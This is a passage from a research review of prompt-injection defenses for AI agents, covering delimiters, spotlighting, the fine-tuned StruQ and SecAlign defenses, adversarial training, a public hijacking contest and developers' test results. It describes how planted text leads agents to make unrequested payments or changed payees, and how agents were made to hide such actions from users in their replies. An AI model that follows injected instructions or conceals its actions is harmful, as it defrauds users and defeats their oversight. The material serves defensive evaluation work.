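Ma and colleagues tested reminders and spotlighting on five models. The static rate is again listed first. Where AutoDojo's rate is lower, a real attacker could use the static text instead.

| Model | No defense | Reminder | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% / 52.4% | 39.3% / 40.4% | 51.7% / 46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% / 34.7% | 45.0% / 29.6% | 54.5% / 36.2% |
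| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% / 16.5% | 4.9% / 5.9% | 13.9% / 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% / 8.7% | 0.8% / 2.1% | 3.1% / 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 1.8% |

The one-sentence reminder did better than spotlighting on every model. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, it cut AutoDojo's successes by roughly two thirds to three quarters, though the attacker had only six rounds to adapt. On GPT-4o-mini, two in five cases were still hijacked with the reminder in place. For requests like the bill, where the user names the action and the file supplies the details, the adaptive attack succeeded 47.1% of the time on that model.

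The reminder's benefit was less consistent on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with coding, shopping and everyday tasks. The success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 59.1% to 51.1% on GPT-4o-mini but rose slightly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 50.5% to 53.6%.

### Stronger kinds of marking

One objection to these re-tests is that they used the weakest form of spotlighting. Ma and colleagues wrapped tool results in delimiters, and Nasr and colleagues also describe their version as delimiter tokens. Hines and colleagues had advised against delimiters in practice, because an attacker who learns them can include them in the planted text to make the untrusted section appear to end early.

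They recommended datamarking with markers that change on every run. If the software picks k characters at random from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing the marker. With five characters from a set of 20, that is 1 in 3.2 million. This solves the problem of forged markers but doesn't stop injections that don't try to forge them.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a defense similar to datamarking. They inserted a special token throughout the retrieved text and instructed the model not to trust anything marked this way. In the test, a user asked Gemini 2.0 about a calendar invitation, and planted text was designed to make it write the user's passport number into the calendar event. With no defense, three automated attacks succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time.

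Spotlighting reduced the success rate of those attacks to between 13% and 75%. When the team developed the attacks again with spotlighting switched on, the attacks succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time. Interleaved markers therefore offer some protection in this setting, but attack success rates remain well above the single-digit rates in the original paper.

Part of the explanation may be that the markers disrupt the planted text rather than highlight it. Hines and colleagues admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Shi and colleagues found that on the earlier Gemini 1.5 it worked mainly by breaking the planted words into unusual tokens, which made the model less likely to read them as instructions. They expect it to work poorly for languages such as Chinese, where one character can carry the meaning of a word. If this is right, it would also explain the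 adaptive results, since an attacker who tests with the markers in place will keep only wording that still works after being broken up.

Some of the low attack success rates on Gemini 1.5 are also due to empty responses. On the smaller Flash model, spotlighting cut one attack's success rate from 97.6% to 3%, but the model returned an empty response in 67.8% of the attacked runs, which left the user without an answer too.

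None of these re-tests included encoding, which had the best original results. It may hold up better than delimiters, but a test with one simple attack and no tools is not enough to show that.

### Why the model still follows the text

Even perfect marking only identifies where text came from. The model still has to work out how to handle that text, and it can't ignore a bill the user has asked it to pay.

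Attackers exploit this by making the planted text look relevant to the user's task. Nasr and colleagues give the example of an injection that presents the attacker's action as a step the agent must complete before doing what the user asked. Sandwiching puts more weight on the user's task, but that gives the agent no reason to skip a step that appears necessary for the task. A second reminder to pay the bill might even make the agent more likely to take the extra step.

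The kinds of attack that worked with these defenses were not measurably different from the kinds that worked without them. This fits the query counts. An injection that worked on the undefended model usually worked on the defended one too, so the attacker didn't need a special trick to defeat spotlighting or sandwiching.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in a public contest, which Microsoft helped run, where 839 people tried to hijack an email assistant. The organizers told contestants how the defenses worked, including a version of spotlighting that combined random delimiters with datamarking, but kept the exact delimiters secret. The leading teams often imitated the formatting that separates one speaker's turn from the next. That formatting is easy to remove, and in a second phase the organizers had software strip it from the emails. But the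 attacks that worked on GPT-4o-mini, the harder of the contest's two models to fool, were mostly emails that seemed to fit the user's task, and software can't filter those out by looking for forbidden symbols.

The changed payee is even harder to defend against. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which an agent asked to pay a bill sent money to the attacker because the planted text looked like ordinary payment details. The defense in that run was a filter, but a warning against following instructions would have the same weakness, because nothing in the text read as an explicit instruction.

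Hines and colleagues compare the underlying problem to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the callers' voices. Moving the tones to different frequencies stopped ordinary speech from triggering the controls by accident, but people could still make free calls by imitating the tones. Phone companies solved this by sending control signals over a separate channel, which current language models lack.

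### A warning that did hold

One prompt measure held up against adaptive attacks in the Gemini tests. Shi and colleagues added a warning after the retrieved text, just before the model responded, not to expose the user's private information. None of the three adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10.8% of the time. Adding the same warning to Gemini 2.5, which Google had also trained against injections, reduced the success rate of the most successful attack from 94.6% to 6.2%.

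The position of the defensive text accounts for some of this. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a description of prompt injection in the system prompt left attack success at 98.2%, almost the same as with no defense. Placing the same description after the retrieved email lowered it to 63.4%, and placing a single worked example there lowered it to 19.8%. But putting this text last also lowered the quality of the model's summaries of harmless emails, from a score of 0.29 to as little as 0.12.

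The rest probably comes from the content of the warning, which forbids exactly what the attacker wants. Such a warning works when the agent never needs to do the forbidden thing, as with the assistant that 2,000 people failed to trick into revealing a secret. But Shi and colleagues note that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also note that the warning probably overfits to their simple test, where the attacker needs just one extra tool call.

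An equivalent warning for the bill is hard to write. "Make no payments" would stop both the attack and the task. "Make only one payment" might help against the added transfer, though the model would still have to enforce it. "Pay only the account on the genuine bill" is what the user wants, but the agent would first have to work out which account that is.

### Are they worth keeping?

The usual argument for these measures is that they add little overhead, leave the agent as useful as before and stop attackers who haven't adapted. The overhead is indeed small. Shi and colleagues estimate that interleaved markers roughly double the length of the untrusted text, typically adding 100 to 200 tokens to a prompt, and a reminder is shorter.

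Some of these defenses preserve utility better than others. In AutoDojo, reminders changed clean utility by −1.8 to +3.5 points, or at most two of the 57 tasks. Spotlighting lowered it by seven points on two models and by 14 on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The entire 14-point drop came from the bank setting, where DeepSeek completed 15 of 16 tasks without delimiters and 7 with them. Ma and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the model may have taken the order to ignore instructions in marked text so literally that it stopped acting on the details in bills. Nasr and colleagues also measured a large loss on Llama 3.3, from 56.7% to 39.2%.

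The claim about unadapted attacks holds up for reminders and sandwiching, which lowered static attack success on every model where it could fall. Delimiters lowered it less reliably, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the static attack succeeded slightly more often with them. The practical value of this protection depends on how many real attackers simply copy published injections, which none of these tests measured.

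A developer therefore has good reason to add a reminder or repeat the user's request, and to put any specific prohibition after the untrusted text. Plain delimiters are harder to justify, because they protect less than a reminder and can result in fewer completed tasks. But none of these measures justifies giving an agent a tool that would otherwise be too dangerous. On most of the models Nasr and colleagues tested, an attacker who tried a few dozen versions of an injection would get through about as easily as if the measures weren't there.

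## Fine-tuning a model to ignore instructions in data

With delimiters and reminders, developers explain how to treat marked text in a few sentences of the prompt and leave the model itself unchanged. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, to teach it what the marks mean. Overlapping teams at UC Berkeley and Meta developed three well-known versions of this defense, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, and each later version was designed to fix a weakness in the one before.

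### StruQ: separate channels

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models something like the parameterized queries used in databases. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a program joins them with reserved tokens that mark where each begins. Before joining them, the program deletes anything in the data that would turn into a reserved token. It repeats this until nothing changes, since deleting one marker could bring together the pieces of another. This prevents an attacker from inserting real markers through the data.

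To teach a model to ignore instructions in data, Chen and colleagues started with an ordinary training set, in which each example has an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. They left half the examples unchanged. In about a quarter, they added an unrelated instruction to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer before the added instruction, so that the original task looked finished. The target answer always responded only to the original instruction.

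StruQ tested its defense on two small open models with 208 text tasks, mostly using an injection that told the model to print one particular word. Hand-written attacks, some of which had succeeded 96% of the time without the defense, succeeded at most 2% of the time with it, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. But a gradient attack still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral, and the paper says the defense is not yet fully secure.

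### SecAlign: preferring one answer to another

StruQ's training makes the right answer more probable, but that doesn't guarantee the attacker's answer becomes less probable, because the model can write so many other texts. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the model on both answers, teaching it to prefer the right one. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes a check for prime numbers, followed by an unrelated question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Nobody has to write the rejected answer, because the training set already contains it as the correct response to the dinosaur question.

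SecAlign uses direct preference optimization, a method that developers also use to train chatbots toward answers people like. Call the input with the injection x. For any answer y, the method measures how far training has moved that answer's probability from its value in the starting model:

shift(y) = log [ P_new(y given x) / P_start(y given x) ]

Training then minimizes

loss = −log σ( β × [ shift(preferred) − shift(rejected) ] )

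Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Both shifts are zero before training, so the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and divides the rejected answer's by 100, the difference in brackets is log 200, about 5.3, and the loss falls to 0.46. The comparison with the starting model limits how far the new model drifts from it. Without that limit, pushing one probability up and the other down tends to produce incoherent text.

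On versions of Llama 3 and Mistral that already followed instructions, the strongest automated attack against this defense succeeded 8% and 1% of the time, respectively. The rates were 45% and 27% with StruQ, and 97% and 89% with no defense. Chen and colleagues also reported no loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

### Meta SecAlign: making it work for agents

None of those tests involved tools. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and ran it on AgentDojo. The attack success rate was zero, but clean utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, so the agent could hardly complete any tasks even when it wasn't under attack.

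SecAlign had always placed the training injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. At the start of an AgentDojo run, the last instruction is the user's own request, which the model ignored, returning an empty answer.

Chen and colleagues moved about half of the training injections to the beginning of the data and had the starting model write the preferred and rejected answers itself, instead of using answers from an older OpenAI model. Either change alone gave a clean utility of 15.5%, and the two together gave 84.5%. The undefended model scored 59.8%, but the improvement seems peculiar to that version of Llama, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in loops. The training lowered clean utility by one or two points on three other models.

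AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against Meta SecAlign 70B, compared with 14.7% against the Llama model it was fine-tuned from. The training also made the model better at rephrasing commands without carrying them out, which it did correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. But a gradient attack on text-only tasks still succeeded 47.1% of the time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't resist strong adaptive attacks.

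### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's 2024 instruction hierarchy extends the same idea from two channels to several. It ranks the developer's system message above the user's message, and the user's message above tool results. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini this way.

In the bill example, an order in the file ranks below the user's request. But an agent can make the added transfer and still pay the bill, so the defense depends heavily on whether training has taught the model to treat an unrequested payment as a conflict. The ranking also depends on the software labeling each message correctly. Meta SecAlign depends on correct labeling too, and its developers say it offers no protection when the agent itself has to decide which part of its input to follow.

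### Reported and re-tested results

Two independent teams re-tested StruQ and SecAlign, using models that the developers had released or supplied. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) objected that the original tests relied mostly on a single injected instruction. They used many instructions, drawn from seven kinds of language task and from multiple-choice exam questions, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the model performed the attacker's task. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) kept the original injected instruction but built a stronger white-box attack.

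Nasr and colleagues used their trained attacker against StruQ and their search attack against Meta SecAlign. The results shown here are the highest from each re-test, or the range where the length of the attack varied.

| Defense | Developers' result | Re-test | Re-tested result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | At most 2% for hand-written attacks; 56% and 58% for a gradient attack | Jia and colleagues | Score of 1.00 on both sets of tasks |
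| | | Pandya and colleagues | 95% on Mistral, 77.5% on Llama 3 |
| | | Nasr and colleagues | Success in every case |
| SecAlign | 1% on Mistral, 8% on Llama 3 | Jia and colleagues | 0.46 on language tasks, 0.88 on exam questions |
| | | Pandya and colleagues | 75% to 82.5% on Mistral, 20% to 72.5% on Llama 3 |
| Meta SecAlign | 1.9% for static attacks on AgentDojo | Nasr and colleagues | 96% on AgentDojo |

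SecAlign keeps some of its advantage over StruQ. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the gradient attack scored 1.00 against both StruQ and the undefended model, so StruQ gave no protection, while SecAlign roughly halved the score on language tasks. These figures come from only 50 language cases and 25 exam cases. Both defenses held up fairly well against a hand-written attack, which scored between 0.03 and 0.14, compared with about 0.5 on the undefended model.

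Much of SecAlign's decline came from changing the injected task. A standard gradient attack, not adjusted for the defense, scored 0.24 on language tasks and 0.72 on exam questions. Adjusting the attack to the defense's markers raised those scores to 0.46 and 0.88.

Pandya and colleagues found that, on 50 examples, the standard gradient attack did no better on average than one that swapped tokens at random, much as Hofer and colleagues found on agents. SecAlign's resistance to the standard attack in the original tests was therefore weak evidence that it would resist a better one. With planted strings of 20 tokens, the original length, the new attack succeeded 75% of the time on Mistral and 20% on Llama 3. With 35 tokens, still far fewer than a planted email can hold, it succeeded 82.5% of the time on Mistral and 72.5% on Llama 3.

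Pandya and colleagues found that even the standard attack, at the original length, succeeded 32.5% of the time on Mistral, while SecAlign's developers had reported at most 1%. Their test used only 40 examples, and they warn that the random starting point can decide whether a search succeeds, which may explain part of the gap.

The AgentDojo result for Meta SecAlign is more worrying than these white-box results because the search attack needed no access to the model's internals. The same attack succeeded in all 80 scenarios on the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, so the fine-tuning stopped it in only about three.

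Against StruQ, the trained attacker often succeeded by writing text that read like a system message. StruQ's filter removes reserved tokens, so it can't stop text that only imitates a system message's style. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking partly by style, whatever the markers indicate.

#### A lower figure for Meta SecAlign

A later re-test found much lower attack success rates. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) added injections to existing benchmarks of agent ability. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2.1% of the time on everyday tasks in simulated consumer apps and 11.8% of the time on customer-service tasks. But even without attacks, the agent completed only 22.9% and 13.6% of these tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's task.

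The search was also short. Wang and colleagues stopped after 12 rounds, and most of the successful searches on this model by Nasr and colleagues took longer. The low clean utility doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged the agent, because the undefended agent in the comparison ran on a different model, from DeepSeek.

#### GPT-4o mini

Outsiders can't compare GPT-4o mini with and without the instruction hierarchy, and results for the finished model differ. The SecAlign team delivered the data as a tool result and measured a 1% success rate for a simple hand-written attack. Jia and colleagues used a stronger hand-written attack and more varied tasks, and measured scores of 0.68 and 0.75.

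Results from agents support the less favorable view. In AutoDojo, the static attack hijacked GPT-4o-mini more than half the time, even though the model had this training. OpenAI's newer models resist that attack far better, so this is evidence only about an early version of the hierarchy.

#### What the training costs

This training does not slow the model down afterward, and it takes fairly little compute. SecAlign changed less than 0.5% of the weights of its small models and needed four GPUs.

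It is less certain how much this fine-tuning reduces a model's general ability. The StruQ and SecAlign teams used a language model to compare answers from their defended and undefended models with those of an older OpenAI model, and both won about equally often. Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended Llama 3. The judge preferred StruQ's answers 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%, whereas equally good answers would be preferred about 50% of the time. On the language tasks, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign. Meta SecAlign's much smaller losses suggest that better training examples can prevent most of this decline.

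### Why training on fixed attacks generalizes poorly

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign all train on injections that their developers generated beforehand. A model can do well on such a set by learning any feature the injections share, even if future attacks lack it. SecAlign models, for example, learned to ignore the last instruction.

The instructions added to the training examples are also all unrelated to the user's task, because they come from random other examples. When the StruQ team ran an automated attack that could write its own injections, 68% of those it produced against the defended models were closely related to the user's task. The team suggested that training on injections written for each task might help.

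The changed payee is even less like the training examples, which add whole instructions and never alter a detail that the task needs. Training on them therefore does not teach the model to treat an account number as suspect.

Researchers who worked on image classifiers ran into the same problem. They trained classifiers on altered pictures, hoping to make them resist alterations in general. Nasr and colleagues recall that when the alterations were weak or prepared in advance, the defense soon failed against new ones. Training gave meaningful robustness only when a program searched for damaging alterations to the current classifier at each step, trained the classifier on them, and then searched again. The goal can be written as

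minimize over models: the average over examples of [ the largest loss that any allowed attack can cause ]

When developers train on fixed attacks, they use examples they already have instead of searching for that largest loss. As the model changes, those examples stop being the ones most likely to fool it, while a fresh search keeps finding attacks that still work. The SecAlign team knew about repeated searching but considered it impractical because the standard gradient attack took more than 30 minutes per example.

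The parallel with images is limited. Robust training protects against the kinds of attack its search covers, and for images researchers could define that range as, for example, small changes to each pixel. Pandya and colleagues point out that text has no such natural boundary. An attacker can write a longer email or invent a new pretext, and no training search will cover every possibility.

### Training against an attacker that also learns

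Developers have since begun to train on attacks found by automated search. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes a common two-stage version, in which the developer runs an automated attacker against the model and then trains the model on the injections that worked. These injections are stronger and more varied than templates, but they target the model as it was before training.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead trained the attacker and the agent together. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, received a reward of 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and −1 for being hijacked. The −0.2 penalty discourages the agent from staying safe by doing nothing. Each side also trained against earlier versions of the other so that the agent would keep its defenses against old attacks.

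In a final stage, two stronger models worked on tasks while the trained attackers tried to hijack them. The researchers fine-tuned the agent to imitate only the runs in which the model completed the task safely. They then tested each version of the agent on 1,187 attacked cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| Training | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
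| Fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Attacker and agent together | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| The same, with earlier versions as opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation of safe runs | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Clean utility also rose slightly, from 77.9% to 80.5%. Training against a learning attacker lowered the attack success rate by about five points more than training against fixed attacks did, a smaller advantage than the last row of the table suggests. The imitation stage accounts for nearly all of the remaining drop, though the trained attackers supplied the injections for that stage. In matched comparisons, both the joint training and the trained attackers' injections improved the result, and combining them worked best.

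The 0.2% was also measured against one attacker. That attacker could revise its text during a run if the task gave it several places to plant an injection, but its weights stayed fixed, so it didn't learn the final agent's weaknesses over many runs. A search like the one that defeated Meta SecAlign could make hundreds of attempts at the same scenario. Like the 0.2%, SecAlign's 8% came from its developers' own strongest attack, and outside testers reached 72.5% on the same model within a year. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train attackers and defenders together could leave exploitable weaknesses.

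These methods also require control over a model's training. A company that builds its agent on a closed commercial model usually can't retrain it this way and has to rely on whatever training the model's developer has done.

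## Frontier models under public and developer testing

If a commercial model resisted prompt injection well enough, an agent built on it could safely read hostile text without other protection. Evidence of how well these models resist injection comes from public contests, in which outsiders attack many models under the same rules, and from the system cards that developers publish with new models.

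### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the 13-model contest that CAISI analyzed. Gray Swan ran the contest over three weeks and designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

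Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a task. In 18 the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The contestant saw the conversation so far, knew which action they had to make the agent take, and wrote text to fill one gap in a file, email or web page. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

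The organizers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's current job, such as inserting a backdoor into code when asked to fix a bug. The contest's attacks therefore resemble the changed payee more than most of AgentDojo's do. The contest didn't vary how closely the harmful action matched the task, so it can't show how much that closeness helps an attacker.

#### Attacks the user doesn't notice

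In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user gets an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

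Software checked the action by comparing the agent's tool calls with the target. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. The organizers took that threshold from earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. They applied both checks in 32 scenarios, only the tool-call check in seven, and only the reply check in two.

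The agent's interface may also show a log of every tool call, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Most users therefore rely on the final reply. If an agent makes an added transfer and mentions it, the user can at least call the bank. A changed payee is harder to notice, because the user expects to read "I have paid the bill".

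The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user passed a second check. Its success rates are therefore lower than they would be under AgentDojo's scoring, which ignores the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about half of those, for a published success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. When Opus 4.5 did so, its reply passed the second check only 24% of the time.

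#### How far the models differed

Some models were much harder to attack than others. Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, compared with 4.8% on the open model Kimi K2 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's models were also among the more robust. The open models, which included Meta SecAlign 70B, a model specially trained to resist injections, generally did worse.

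The results for individual scenarios show the same gap. About 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 produced roughly 60 successes, and nobody succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios, whereas contestants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The published results leave out four trial scenarios.) Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, so the number of attackers probably doesn't explain the gap.

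Attack success also varied by setting. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% on agents operating a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable when operating a computer, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. Opus 4.5 was also most vulnerable there, at 1.1%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have more closely resembled the models' safety training. If so, a model's robustness in a familiar setting is limited evidence of its robustness in an unfamiliar one.

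More capable models weren't reliably more robust. Across the 13 models, scores on a graduate-level science test had a weak, statistically insignificant negative correlation with attack success (r = −0.31). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attack success rates against them in the contest differed by nearly a factor of two. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better, so a developer's training methods may matter more than general ability.

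An expert working alone could achieve higher success rates than Dziemian and colleagues report, because their rates average the efforts of experts and beginners. They call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, since contestants saw more than a real attacker usually would, but that claim is too strong. For every model, successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants hadn't run out of working attacks when the contest ended.

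### What transferred between models

After the contest, the organizers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and tried them on every model in the contest and on two that contestants hadn't attacked, including Gemini 3 Pro. They used only 2,449 of the attacks on models that can't process images.

| Model | Success rate in the contest | Success rate of the collected attacks |
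|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the contest | 16% |

The rates in the second column are higher because every attack in the collection had already worked at least once. But they understate the risk to the strongest models, because most of those attacks targeted weaker ones.

These tests are the source of the figures behind CAISI's finding that attacks on robust models also work on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Attacks on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on all the other models except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time.

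An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses therefore has good reason to develop the attack on the strongest model available. Some of this transfer may come from the contest's format, since contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. The 44 attacks are also a small sample from a few skilled people.

Some attacks also transferred between tasks. One contestant submitted 63 texts that differed only slightly in wording, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence that the leading models share a weakness, perhaps in how developers train them to follow instructions.

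The organizers also reran the collected attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten. At least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models. The attacks contestants found were therefore fairly reliable, and their low success rate on Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) mostly reflects how hard it is to find a working attack.

### What developers report

Gray Swan planned to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and models, and developers have since used its tests when preparing releases. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists Gray Swan's indirect-injection arena and a public bounty among the outside tests of the company's open model.

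Anthropic's system cards have some of the most detailed figures. The results below come from SuperAlign, which reproduces figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and from VentureBeat, which covered the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Extra safeguards off | Extra safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | Scenarios hijacked within 200 attempts | 0% | 0% |
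| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Scenarios hijacked within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browsing the web with thinking on | Single attempts that succeeded | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The attacker in the Opus 4.6 coding and computer-use tests was Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its attempts. Anthropic lists both tests under robustness against adaptive attackers. The model resisted every attack on its coding agent, but attacks succeeded in most of the computer-use scenarios. If there were 14 of those scenarios, as the percentages suggest, attacks succeeded in three fewer with safeguards. The safeguards helped far more in the browser, where they cut the attack success rate from nearly one attempt in three to one in 200.

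Anthropic builds these safeguards into the software around the model in its own products. Another company's browser agent built on Opus 4.8 may not have them, and 31.5% is then a better guide than 0.5%. Anthropic also left its production protections off during a live public bug bounty for Opus 4.8, and according to the blog cozypet, it described the resulting robustness as a lower bound. That description fits Anthropic's own protected products, but for a company that uses the model without such protections, the result is an estimate.

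#### Claude Opus 5 and 5.5

Models have also become harder to hijack without safeguards. With safeguards off and thinking on, browser attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% on Opus 4.8, and 5.9% on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general sale. On Opus 5, released in July 2026, no browser attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

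How much progress that zero represents depends on how Anthropic configured the agent, since Opus 4.8 had already reached zero across 129 environments with safeguards on and thinking off. The result is also compatible with a failure rate of around 2%, even if the 129 environments were a random sample of similar scenarios. If attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a sample of that size would contain no breakable ones about 5% of the time (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05), and a stronger attacker might break more of them.

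On Gray Swan's broader injection benchmark, The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This is a substantial improvement, but part of it could come from the model having seen similar attacks in training, which may help less against new kinds of attack. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the contest's attacks on its own models to help make those models more robust.

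Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Anthropic ran its agent-safety tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model simply as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. But in the card's summary, Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

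#### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026 and predates the current GPT-6.2 Astra, more narrowly. It used known attacks on connectors, the links that let a model use outside services, so the attacker did not adapt. OpenAI reports a robustness score, where higher is better, whereas Anthropic reports attack success, where lower is better. Reversing the scale still would not show how GPT-5.5 holds up against an attacker who adapts. The card for the earlier GPT-5.2 had results from several injection benchmarks, but VentureBeat found no breakdown by type of agent and no rates for repeated attempts.

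Google's card for Gemini 3 reported only improvements over earlier models, not how often attacks still succeeded. The attacks collected in the contest worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. This outside evidence supports Google's claim of progress, but the comparison favors the newer model because contestants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro.

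Some evidence on Gemini 4 comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services. The benchmark consists of long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks based on incidents the company has studied. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in making its benchmark look hard. If the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is very robust against other existing tests, but the fact that no attack succeeded on them did not mean the model was immune.

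In 2025, adaptive attacks also undid much of the benefit of the defenses that Shi and colleagues at Google tested on Gemini. The team responded by continuing to run adaptive attacks against each new version of the model. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro later had the highest attack success rate in the public contest.

#### Why the figures don't form a ranking

None of these numbers shows which developer has the safest current model. Two figures are comparable only if the testers used the same kind of agent, gave the attacker the same number of attempts and the same chance to adapt, and made the same choice about safeguards. Both figures must also count the same unit, either attempts or scenarios.

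The choice of test can change a single model's result almost tenfold. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the public contest and 4.7% of the time on one attempt in Gray Swan's benchmark, which used attacks that had already worked on other models. A difference of a few percentage points between two companies' cards could easily come from differences in the tests.

Attack success also varied with whether thinking was on. Most models in the contest ran with it off. In the transfer tests, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it. But attacks on the protected Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and 0% without it. Neither result is enough to recommend a setting for other models.

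### Whether developers think they can solve it

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. Anthropic's staff have sounded more optimistic about recent progress. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its scores on other tests (Willison, 2026). According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Cherny also put injection attacks' success rate at about zero when Anthropic combines the model with injection probes and Auto Mode, a setting in its coding tool.

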